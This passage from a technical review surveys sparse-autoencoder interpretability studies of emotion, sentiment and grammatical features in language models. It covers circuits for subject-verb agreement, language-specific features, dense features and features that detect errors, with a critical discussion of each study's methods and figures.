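*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) uses SAEs to study anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. It covers six Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, all with public SAEs for every layer. The data were 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotions. The prompt ended with "the emotion implied is:", and the researchers compared the logits of the six answers.

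They selected features at the final token in four steps:

1. For each emotion, keep the features whose average strength is in the top 10%, leaving out those active on fewer than 1% of texts.
2. Ablate each feature and measure how the logits of the six emotions change.
3. Discard features that affect all the emotions about equally.
4. Ablate the strongest remaining features together, adding more until the effect levels off.

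The third step uses entropy, which is low when a feature's effect falls mainly on one emotion and high when the effect is spread evenly across emotions. On average, the procedure left 251 features per model, or 3.3 per layer for each emotion.

Ablating the selected features in a late layer of Gemma-2-9B changed up to about 80% of previously correct answers, compared with fewer than 20% in early layers. Across models, fear depended on the fewest features. These had the largest average effects, and fear answers were the easiest to change. Disgust depended on more features with weaker effects. When Shu and colleagues copied disgust features into texts about other emotions, the model often answered "anger" instead of "disgust".

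The procedure selects features for their effect on the answers, so the large effects of ablation are partly a result of that selection. The increase in later layers may occur because the features represent an emotion in the text more clearly there, or because they represent the word the model is about to produce. Testing the same features on ordinary text, far from any question about emotion, would help distinguish these explanations.

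Shu and colleagues argue that the organisation of the features explains why models perform worse on some emotions. They measure performance by F1, which combines the precision and recall of the model's answers. The average F1 was 0.42 for disgust and 0.32 for surprise, while fear, joy and sadness scored between 0.73 and 0.82. The explanation fits disgust, whose features are weak and tend to be active together with those for anger (a correlation of 0.48). It fits surprise less well, because surprise has the lowest F1 even though its features are nearly as concentrated as those for fear. The researchers point to the overlap between surprise and joy (a correlation of 0.30).

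Some of the confusion may come from the texts, because a person who reports disgust may also be angry, and each text can have only one label. The researchers sometimes found separate groups of disgust examples for physical contamination and offensive behaviour, so even "a disgust feature" may be too broad a description.

Amplifying disgust features raised the F1 for disgust to about 0.6 and left most other emotions unchanged. Amplifying surprise features made nearly all the emotions worse, because the model began to label other texts as surprise. Shu and colleagues then used labelled examples to learn a separate multiplier for each feature. The average F1 over all six emotions rose from 0.60 to 0.70, with disgust rising to 0.68 and surprise to 0.47. The improvement persisted when they removed texts containing words strongly associated with a label, which makes word-spotting a less likely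 explanation.

### Emotion features and human ratings

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, June 2025) compared SAE features with human ratings of words. For each of 26 emotions, the researchers took words that people associate with the emotion's name and selected up to ten whose SAE codes were most similar to the code for that name. The "emotion space" included every feature active on any of those words.

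This criterion is loose. In Gemma2-9B-IT, the English emotion space contained 8,249 of the SAE's 16,384 features, or about half. Many of them probably respond to spelling, word class or topic, and the procedure doesn't remove them.

Wu and colleagues compressed the space to three dimensions and found that each one correlated with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how calm or agitated it is). But they used the emotion labels to guide the compression. Since joy is pleasant and fear is unpleasant, an arrangement that separates emotions will tend to reflect valence as well. The alignment is more credible because it also appears without an SAE. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), the layout of emotions matched human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

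In a second test, Wu and colleagues trained models on different groups of features to predict valence and arousal ratings for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features shared by the English and Chinese emotion spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the full feature dictionary did, and better than features outside both spaces. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. Predictions also worked across languages, though less accurately. These results suggest that the shared features carry information about emotion that does not depend on one language. However, each prediction combined many features, so the test does not identify a single feature for valence.

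To steer the models, Wu and colleagues selected a subset of each emotion's features and added their directions together into a vector. The English vector for fear in Gemma used 45 of 986 features. They asked the models to write sentences based on 400 neutral words, and a separate classifier judged the emotion of each sentence. Stronger steering raised the score for the intended emotion in both Gemma and Llama. When they steered Gemma towards anger, a response to a moving painting became a complaint that the work was an insult. Because each vector combines several features, these results support a causal role for the sets but provide little evidence about individual features.

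### A sentiment feature on reviews

The strongest evidence is for a direction that plays a causal role in classifying sentiment, and the next strongest is for sets of SAE features that influence answers about particular emotions. The evidence for a single SAE sentiment feature is much weaker. Such a feature would need high precision and recall on labelled reviews, and none of these studies reports both for one feature.

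The benchmark by Gao and colleagues, which includes Amazon reviews, measures prediction loss. In GPT-2 small, its score rose and then fell as they allowed more features to be active at once. How well a single feature matches a property therefore depends partly on the sparse autoencoder's settings.

Tigges and colleagues came closest to measuring precision. They had GPT-4 label web-text tokens in the top and bottom 0.1% of values along their sentiment directions in GPT-2 small. The labels agreed with the directions 78 to 89% of the time, depending on the method. Because the test covered only these extremes, it doesn't measure recall, and people made only a cursory check of GPT-4's labels.

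A test on reviews would also need a suitable mix of texts, because a feature's precision depends on the ratio of positive to negative reviews. Suppose a feature fires on 60% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. With equal numbers of each, its precision is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. With five positive reviews for every negative one, its precision rises to 3/3.1, or about 97%, while its recall stays at 60%. The test would also need neutral text, which was missing from the evaluation of the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in 2017.

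## Subject-verb agreement features, 2024 to 2026

Subject-verb agreement in English gives researchers a clearer target than sentiment, because people can disagree about whether a review is negative. In "the men in the park are", the verb is plural because "men" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "park", is singular. Replacing "men" with "man" gives a minimal pair in which the correct verb changes to "is".

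Researchers used agreement to test the syntax of language models well before SAEs. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, cite such tests from 2016 onwards. They explain that the rule is simple to state, but a model that looks only at the last few words cannot follow it, because any number of words can come between subject and verb. To get agreement right, a model has to register the subject's number, carry that information to the verb's position, and favour the matching form.

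### Building a circuit from features

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits for agreement from SAE features. They trained SAEs on the embeddings of Pythia-70M (the vectors it first assigns to tokens) and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each of its six layers. This gave 19 SAEs with 32,768 features each.

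These SAEs failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues included the missing part in their analysis by treating each reconstruction error as a component of the circuit, alongside the features.

The next step was to find the components that affect the verb. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If a component has the value a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, its indirect effect is the change in m when a′ replaces a on the first prompt. Cunningham and colleagues had traced their closing-bracket feature by ablating earlier features one at a time, but doing this for more than 600,000 features at every token would be very slow.

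Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effects from slopes:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × dm/da

A single backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all components at once. The estimate can fail when the effect isn't linear. Suppose a feature has no effect until its strength passes 1, and m then rises by 1 for each further unit. Moving the feature from 0 to 4 raises m by 3, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Averaging the slope over ten evenly spaced strengths (0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 4) gives 0.8, and multiplying that by the change of 4 gives an estimate of 3.2. The simple estimate was accurate for most components but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so the researchers used the average of ten slopes.

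They kept the components whose average effect exceeded a threshold, then selected the connections between them in a similar way. In these experiments, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes in the circuit.

### Size and faithfulness

The team tested four types of sentence, each with a singular and a plural version:

| Type | Example prompt | Verb must agree with |
|---|---|---|
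| Simple | The parents | parents |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | managers |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | athlete |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | secretaries |

To see how much of the behaviour a circuit C explains, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

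M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone separates the right verb from the wrong one as well as the whole model does. The published version of the paper, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), adds results for Gemma-2-2B with public SAEs. About 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of the performance. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the models' performance on the task, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

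These figures cover only the later two-thirds of each circuit. Early components mostly handle particular words, and the researchers tested the circuit on sentences with different words from those they used to find it.

The comparison also favours features in two ways. First, an error node is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than a neuron, as the researchers acknowledge. When they removed the residual-stream errors, performance fell severely, so the features alone do not reach the same faithfulness. Second, "neuron" here means any coordinate of the residual stream or of the attention and MLP outputs, and the architecture gives none of these coordinates a special role. Neurons in the usual sense, which sit just after the MLP's non-linear step, would have been a stronger baseline.

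Raters also found the features easier to interpret than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 62 to the features most important for agreement, 53 to random features and about 30 to the neurons most important for agreement. The raters came from an online community of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues noticed that the raters often described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern such as plural nouns. Human-written labels may therefore understate how many features are syntactic.

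### How the circuit crosses a clause

In "The girls that the teacher sees", the next verb has to agree with "girls". Marks and colleagues found two routes through a small circuit for such sentences. Both begin with features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural. On the first route, these features promote matching verbs directly. The second route also uses features that detect the start and end of the phrase or clause modifying the subject, which help move the number information to the last word of that phrase or clause. Gemma also has features that stay active from a noun to the end of its noun phrase and track the noun's number.

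The Pythia circuit for this sentence type has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so the two-route description accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour. This is low for a circuit this size, since about 100 nodes explain most of the performance on average across the four types. Agreement across a relative clause probably depends on more components than the easier types do.

In Pythia, the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features. Many of these features detect both "that" in "the girls that the teacher sees" and "near" in "the secretaries near the cars". The two structures are grammatically different, but agreement mostly requires the model to detect that something separates the subject from its verb. A label such as "relative clause feature" would be too narrow for many of these features.

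Marks and colleagues also searched automatically for other behaviours and built circuits for thousands of them. One circuit predicts "to" before an infinitive. It has separate mechanisms for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and for verbs that take an object before "to", as in "They asked us to".

### One prompt through Pythia-70M

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) returned to Pythia-70M with newly trained SAEs. They used three of the sentence collections from Marks and colleagues and added 200 pairs with longer relative clauses. Some of their SAEs decompose what each attention and MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Others decompose the embeddings and the unembedding matrix, whose vectors turn the final residual stream into a score for each token.

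Their measure combines the log ratios of singular to plural forms for 367 verbs, because they judged that no single pair of verbs was reliable. A feature that favours "is" over "are", for example, may be responding to something other than number, such as whether an "-ing" form should follow. The measure gives less weight to verbs the model is unlikely to use, and penalises an intervention that changes which verb the model prefers or whether it produces a verb at all.

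To find candidate features, they compared strengths on singular and plural prompts using Cliff's delta:

δ = P(plural > singular) − P(plural < singular)

This score is 1 if the feature always activates more strongly on a plural prompt than on a singular one, and 0 if it doesn't tend to activate more strongly on either. They kept features with a score above 0.7 or below −0.7, then patched them to test their effect on the verb.

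In the prompt "The dogs that the woman sees", the first-layer MLP's output at "dogs" depends on that word alone, because attention has not yet taken effect. A feature there, labeled 0:mlp:134 for its layer, component and number, activates strongly on plural nouns. The information then reaches the last word, "sees", by two routes.

On the direct route, attention in the last layer carries the plural signal from "dogs" to "sees", where it activates 5:attn:966, a feature that promotes plural verbs. When Solinsky and Pakhomov took plural sentences of this type and set 0:mlp:134 to its value in singular sentences, 5:attn:966 moved on average 75% of the way to its own value in singular sentences.

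The indirect route passes through "that", the word right after the subject. Two features compete there, 2:attn:1119 for singular subjects and 2:attn:4007 for plural ones. The singular feature inhibits 4:attn:429, a feature at "sees" that favours plural verbs. A plural subject inhibits 2:attn:1119, which lifts the inhibition on 4:attn:429.

Both routes end at the unembedding matrix. One feature there, wu:3016, favours singular verbs such as "is" and "includes" by default, but a plural subject suppresses it. Another, wu:2871, favours plural verbs, including Portuguese "são" and French "sont". Suppressing the singular verbs had a larger effect than promoting the plural ones.

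This account fits the one from Marks and colleagues well. Although they trained different SAEs, their circuit also has a direct route and a second route through the word after the subject. But both studies used largely the same sentences, so the match is little evidence that the account holds for other kinds of text.

The indirect route also helps explain an agreement error. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but 4:attn:429 is still active because "boys" is plural. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature from "mother", the model's preference for a singular verb increased. The feature predicts this error as well as correct behaviour, which is good evidence that the model uses it.

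Another feature, 4:mlp:961, shows that steering alone can mislead. Setting it to a high value strongly and consistently produced plural verbs after phrases such as "The man that the dog sees". But without steering, the feature's values in those phrases tracked "dog", the noun inside the clause, so Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that the model does not use the feature for agreement with the main subject.

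### Does the model mark only the plural?

Nearly all the number features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found on nouns were high for plurals and low for singulars. Linguists call a system privative if it marks one value and treats the other as the default, as English does with the plural "-s". The researchers inferred that Pythia-70M represents number this way, then looked for the same pattern in the embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

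To measure how far a feature can turn a plural prompt into a singular one, they gave it the value it has on the matching singular prompt and calculated:

strength = (B(plural, patched) − B(plural)) / (B(singular) − B(plural))

B is the score for preferring singular verbs. A strength of 1 means the patch had the same effect as changing the noun. The reverse test puts the plural value into the singular prompt. The table gives both results for the leading embedding feature in each model.

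| Model | Sentence type | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Across a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70M | Within a relative clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Across a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Within a relative clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
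| Llama-3.1-8B | Across a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Within a relative clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Suppose B is 2 on a singular prompt and −2 on its plural partner. Patching the plural prompt with a strength of 0.64 raises its score to −2 + 0.64 × 4 = 0.56, so the model slightly prefers singular verbs. In the other direction, a strength of 0.21 lowers the singular prompt's score from 2 to 1.16, and the model still prefers singular verbs. When the two starting scores are equally far from zero, the patch's strength has to exceed 0.5 to reverse the preference.

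In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural worked better than adding it, but Llama's leading feature showed the opposite. The other part of the finding was better supported. Among the embedding features with a large enough effect, only one across the three models was higher for singulars, and it appeared in Llama on one sentence type. Some singular noun features also appeared in Pythia on longer sentences.

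The replication covers only the start of the circuit, since the researchers did not trace the rest in the larger models. It also required more computation. Their quick gradient-based search missed important features in these models, so they patched every embedding feature, 16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama.

A shortage of singular features doesn't by itself show how a model represents number, because many SAEs add a constant to every reconstruction, which can absorb whatever is most common. If singular nouns lie close to the average activation, an SAE may need a feature only for plurals. As with sentiment, a comparison with neutral cases is a better test. Words without number should fall between singular and plural nouns if the model uses a two-sided axis, but should look like singular nouns on the privative account, in which only the plural is marked. Yao and colleagues found the second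 pattern in ten neurons of Pythia-1B, which were strongly active on plural subjects and about as active on singular subjects as on non-nouns. This supports the privative account without relying on an SAE.

The claim applies more clearly to nouns than to verbs. The feature wu:3016 promotes singular verbs, and suppressing it was the most important step in choosing a verb. So the singular may be unmarked on the subject but still have its own feature at the output.

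### One plural or several

In Pythia-70M, eight embedding features for plural nouns passed the test on sentences with a relative clause. One is strongest on people ("teachers", "voters"), another on objects ("lamps", "cameras"), and a third on words to do with art, religion and learning. Each detects some plurals precisely but misses many others. Gemma and Llama had larger dictionaries, but each had one dominant feature, along with one or two weaker ones on some sentence types.

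The eight strengths for making a plural prompt singular add up to 3.6. Changing the noun itself corresponds to a strength of 1, so the eight strengths cannot be separate contributions. Solinsky and Pakhomov note that many feature directions overlap, so editing one also changes part of what the others represent. They also suspect that their SAEs split some features unnecessarily, because 0:mlp:134 and a second plural feature behaved almost identically.

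### Agreement in ordinary neurons

Yao and colleagues studied agreement without SAEs. They looked for neurons just after the non-linear step in the MLP layers of Pythia-1B, using prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". They measured the agreement gap, which is the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. They ranked the neurons with a gradient-based estimate, then added a few by hand and removed those that made little difference.

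The resulting circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural, the head carries this information to the end of the prompt, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb. Some of the eight work against the correct form.

Normally the average gap is 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with average values reduced it to 0.76, a loss of 78%. Replacing them with activations from the prompt with the opposite grammatical number changed the gap to −2.29. Changing the noun would have given −3.48, so this swap produced (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 83%, of the full effect. The same circuit scored 73% and 82% on sentences from Wikipedia. Most of the head's contribution passed through a single direction.

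The researchers made several judgement calls in building the circuit and do not claim it is complete. They left out the first MLP layer because removing it damages the model in general, and they suspect this layer constructs the number information. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number information. The circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb.

The team also tracked agreement during training, in Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M. The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but the mechanism kept changing. In most runs, the number of neurons needed at the subject fell while accuracy stayed about the same. The main attention heads often changed too, and no model ended training with the same top three heads it had soon after learning the task. A circuit therefore describes one model at one stage of training, even if the behaviour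 is stable.

### What SAEs add

The small size of feature circuits is no longer as strong an argument for SAEs as it seemed in 2024. Yao and colleagues cite *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) for the finding that circuits made of MLP activations can be as sparse as those made of SAE features. Their own 18 neurons also suggest this, but that count is not directly comparable with the 100 nodes of Marks and colleagues, because the models and measures differ and Yao and colleagues count a whole attention head as one component.

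The evidence that SAEs are useful is stronger for reading and editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses women. On balanced data, its predictions matched profession 62% of the time and gender 87% of the time. After a person inspected the important features and removed those related to gender, the figures were 88% and 54%. The researchers could not interpret the neurons well enough to repeat this, so they used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove. Removing those neurons gave 76% and 73%, while removing features chosen the same way gave 88% and 54%. Here too, however, the neurons included coordinates of the residual stream.

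The SAE work gives more detail about which plurals a feature covers and how the two routes interact. The neuron circuit is simpler, and its tests cover a wider range of sentence types. A neuron or feature that carries grammatical number in these sentences may still respond to something unrelated in other text, so its role in a circuit does not show that it is monosemantic.

Neither approach fully explains how the model finds the subject, the most syntactic part of the task. Attention heads select earlier tokens by matching query vectors with key vectors. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on these vectors, expecting to find a feature that marks the subject of the verb. They ablated each of 1,024 features in the query vector of the head that contributes most to the direct route. Ablation weakened the link between the plural noun and the plural verb by more than half for about 11.0% of the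 features, compared with 11.6% of random directions. The SAE features were therefore no better than random directions at identifying what directs the head to the subject.

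## Other grammatical features, 2025 to 2026

Agreement is only one rule, so studying it reveals little about how much other grammar SAE features capture. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for features that match 18 properties from a linguistics textbook. They sorted these properties into six levels: phonetics (speech sounds), phonology (sound patterns), morphology (the forms of words), syntax, semantics, and pragmatics (how people use language in context, for instance to be polite). The revised version, *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025), drops phonetics and phonology and covers 145 properties, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese.

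### Two scores for many properties

For each property, *LinguaLens* uses 50 sentences that have it and 50 edited copies that don't. In the first version, some edits changed only the relevant word. This often produced an ungrammatical sentence, such as "I like these book" for plural nouns, so the researchers also wrote grammatical alternatives, such as "I like this book".

Their first score, feature representation confidence (FRC), measures how well a feature's firing follows the property. For each pair, they record whether the feature is active on the original and on the edited copy. In *LinguaLens*, a feature counts as active when it reaches its median activation on the whole collection. They then calculate:

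PS = P(active on the original, given that it is inactive on the copy)

PN = P(inactive on the copy, given that it is active on the original)

FRC = 2 × PS × PN / (PS + PN)

PS stands for probability of sufficiency and PN for probability of necessity. In an invented example with 50 pairs, a feature is active only on the original in 36 pairs, on both sentences in 5, on neither in 8 and only on the copy in 1. PS is then 36/44 = 0.82, PN is 36/41 = 0.88, and FRC is 0.85.

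The score compares each sentence only with its edited copy, so a feature can score 1 and still respond to unrelated things in other text. Jing and colleagues also selected and scored features on the same sentences. Feature indices in their results exceed 259,000, and with so many candidates per layer, some will fit a small set of sentences for reasons unrelated to what is being tested. Scoring the selected features on new sentences would be a fairer test.

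The second score, feature intervention confidence (FIC), measures how well a feature controls the property. Jing and colleagues set the feature to 0 (ablation) or to 10 (enhancement) while the model wrote text. GPT-4o then judged whether the property had become less or more prominent than in the model's usual output. They did the same with random features as a control. Let A be the share of successful ablations and H the share of successful enhancements, with A₀ and H₀ for the control:

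E₁ = (A − A₀) / A

E₂ = (H − H₀) / (1 − H₀)

FIC = 2 × E₁ × E₂ / (E₁ + E₂)

The table gives both scores as percentages. The FRC values come from the first version.

| Property | Layer | FRC | Enhancement (control) | Ablation (control) | FIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 | 100.0 | 12 (4) | 48 (44) | 8.3 |
| Linking verb | 18 | 92.4 | 52 (24) | 48 (40) | 22.9 |
| Politeness | 31 | 98.1 | 60 (32) | 44 (20) | 46.9 |

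For politeness, E₁ is 0.24/0.44 = 0.55 and E₂ is 0.28/0.68 = 0.41, which gives an FIC of 0.47. The past-tense feature identifies past tense perfectly on the test sentences but hardly controls it. If each rate comes from 50 outputs, the feature outperforms the control by four outputs for enhancement and two for ablation, which could easily be chance. Jing and colleagues nonetheless conclude that all the features they intervened on show clear causal effects. They used GPT-4o as a judge because people could not easily see any difference when only one feature changed.

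The researchers suggest that ablation may have weak effects because several features share control of a property. They tested this for similes and politeness by changing up to four related features in layer 26 at once. Changing random features moved the results in the same way, so the extra features added little. Intervening in several layers might work better, since they found that most properties activate features in many layers.

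This spread also makes it hard to assign a property to one part of the model. *LinguaLens* places pragmatic functions in layers 8 to 15 and deeper semantics in layers 16 to 31, but the politeness feature it uses for interventions is in layer 31.

The speech-sound features for vowels, sibilants (sounds such as "s") and stress all had an FRC of 100, which Jing and colleagues took as evidence that the model has learned the phonetic alphabet. That interpretation needs particular caution, because if the test sentences contained phonetic symbols, a feature could score 100 by responding to the characters, much as the Arabic feature responds to a script.

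### Grammar across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for grammatical features shared by languages with very different structures. If a feature fires on past-tense verbs in Turkish and Hindi as well as English, it can't be responding only to the letters "-ed". Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, summarise that study as showing that features shared among languages often capture abstract grammatical concepts. They also note that interventions in such work typically change one feature in a middle layer.

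Andrylie and colleagues themselves looked for features that belong to one language. They used public SAEs for the MLP outputs of Llama 3.2 1B and text in 15 languages. To count as specific to Russian, for example, a feature had to meet three conditions:

- it fires on more than 10% of Russian tokens;
- it fires in at least 98% of the Russian examples;
- in every other language, it fires less than half as often as in Russian.

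Of about two million features, 540 met these conditions for at least one language. Most were in the middle and later layers. A separate search found 503 features shared by several languages, and those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers.

Russian is a useful example because its word endings carry a lot of grammar. Nouns change form to mark case, their role in the sentence, and verbs mark tense and aspect, such as whether an action is complete. Andrylie and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe each feature from its strongest examples. The descriptions of Russian features mention prefixes and other word parts in layers 4 and 6, and stems, suffixes, case, tense and aspect in layers 7 to 12.

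These descriptions are weak evidence for a feature that represents a specific case, such as the genitive. When a language model used them to predict where features fire, precision averaged 0.85 and recall 0.64 across languages. The selection rule also tends to exclude narrow features, because few individual cases or tenses appear in 98% of sentences. The Russian features it finds are therefore more likely to respond to inflected words in general than to a single case or tense.

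The label "language-specific" can be misleading. One Turkish feature in layer 10 fires most strongly on verb endings in Romance languages, although it fires more often in Turkish.

Suppressing a language's features raised the model's perplexity mainly in that language, which suggests that the effect is well contained. But on a test of pronoun interpretation, where guessing gives 50%, suppressing the Russian features in all layers lowered accuracy from 81% to 58% in English and only from 60% to 56% in Russian. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed them only in layers 3 to 13, Russian accuracy did not change and English accuracy rose slightly. Neither test shows whether the model uses the features for case or tense.

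### Features that fire on many tokens

Andrylie and colleagues kept only features active on more than 10% of tokens. Other researchers often regard such features as faults, partly because a feature that fires on a third of all text is hard to describe. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of these "dense" features represent something real in the model.

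Their main experiment used activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed every direction that the dense features cover, then trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed an equal number of directions belonging to rarer features, dense features still appeared. If SAE training produced dense features by itself, it should have produced new ones in both cases.

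Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense features into groups. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and some promote tokens that begin with a particular letter. Others, which they call meaningful-word features, activate depending on a token's part of speech. The name suggests a distinction between content words, such as nouns and verbs, and function words, such as "the" and "of".

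A dense part-of-speech feature would challenge the assumption that grammatical features are sparse. In the earlier example, two properties share one number. If each property occurs with probability p, sharing gives an average error of 2p², while reserving the number for one property gives p(1 − p), so sharing is worse once p exceeds 1/3. A network would therefore have a lower error if a very common property, such as being a content word, had its own direction.

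Such a property is harder for an SAE to capture. In a TopK SAE with k = 32, a dense feature takes up one of the 32 places at every token where it is active. Narrower features that combine part of speech with topic may work better, as with the many features for "the" in different subjects. If so, a search for one rare, precise noun feature could fail even though the model represents nouns clearly.

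Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner. Sun and colleagues conclude that the SAE uses two features to represent one line, which a single signed feature, as in AbsTopK, could represent. But the retraining experiment treats all dense features as one group, so it does not separately confirm the part-of-speech features.

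### Looking for features that detect errors

The studies so far looked for features that respond to a property of well-formed text. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, asked whether models have features that detect grammatical errors and make sentences containing them less likely, and concluded that models mostly do not.

They used BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other breaks a rule. It covers 13 phenomena, including agreement, quantifiers, and words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context. The six models were GPT-2 small, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5, with SAEs at four depths in each. All six gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 74% to 80% of pairs, so they clearly encode some of the relevant grammar.

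To find candidate features, Hardy and Padó calculated a sensitivity score for each one:

Φ = average of (strength on the ungrammatical sentence − strength on the grammatical one)

The average runs over all pairs and token positions. They took the features with the highest scores at one layer, ablated them together, and measured the change in each sentence's log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. They also ablated an equal number of random features. Features that detect errors should meet three criteria:

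- Causal effect: ablating them makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, and by more than ablating random features does.
- Stability: ablating them changes grammatical sentences by less than 0.05 on average, and the change does not differ significantly from the effect of random features.
- Preference: ablating them affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, again compared with random features.

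Each criterion rules out a different false positive. Without a random control, any damage to the model might look like an effect. A feature that makes all sentences less likely would pass the causal test but fail on stability. The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each criterion in at least one layer, including the statistical test. The last column counts the phenomena that met all three in the same layer.

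| Model | Causal effect | Stability | Preference | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Candidate features widely passed the causal test under ablation because they lower the probability of ungrammatical sentences, but they usually lower the probability of grammatical ones by a similar amount. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, ablation raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical sentences by 0.23. Hardy and Padó conclude that such features often carry information about how fluent a sentence is in general. They also found no single feature that worked for all the phenomena.

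The preference criterion is less informative than it looks because it compares the two sentences' log-likelihoods after ablation, instead of how much each one changed. For agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "these books", ablation in GPT-2 raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and of grammatical ones by only 0.05. The criterion still wasn't met, because the grammatical sentences remained more likely. For words such as "ever", the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences was 3.90 higher than that of grammatical ones after ablation, which meets the criterion. But it was also 3.82 higher after random ablation, so nearly all of that difference was unrelated to the chosen features.

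The stability criterion can also be too strict. Irregular word forms failed it because targeted and random ablation changed grammatical sentences by significantly different amounts, even though the targeted ablation changed them less (0.016 versus 0.029). Still, for 10 of the 13 phenomena in GPT-2, grammatical sentences changed by more than 0.05 at the layer reported, so most of these failures do not depend on the significance test.

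Even the one success is uncertain. Hardy and Padó do not name the phenomenon, and none of the phenomena in their detailed GPT-2 results meets all three criteria, although those results are supposed to show each phenomenon at the layer where it meets the most.

They offer three possible explanations for the negative result. One is that the sensitivity score picked the wrong features. Suppose one feature is 0.1 stronger on every ungrammatical sentence, while another is 5 stronger on 3% of them and unchanged on the rest. The average increases are 0.1 and 0.15, so the less reliable feature ranks higher. Ablating only the top-ranked feature also mostly failed the stability test, so ablating too many features at once is not the only problem.

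Second, the SAEs may lack the right features, perhaps because of feature absorption. Third, the model may spread the information over several layers, in which case ablating one layer at a time would miss it.

An error detector might also be of little use to a model. The agreement circuits described earlier make "are" more likely than "is" at the token before the verb, so a feature that fires on the wrong verb can only change the probabilities of later words. A model can therefore assign low probability to an ungrammatical sentence by predicting the correct form, without ever detecting the error.

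### Words in their syntactic positions

A further possibility is that some grammatical structure does not take the form of separate features at all. To represent "the actor will see the chef", a model has to record who sees whom. Features for "actor", "see" and "chef" would not be enough, since they would be equally active for "the chef will see the actor". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether models combine words with positions in a systematic way. Their hypothesis is that an activation has the form:

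h = W vec(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a vector for a word, rᵢ is a vector for its position, such as subject, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. vec flattens the resulting table into one long vector, and W and b fit that vector to the model's activations.

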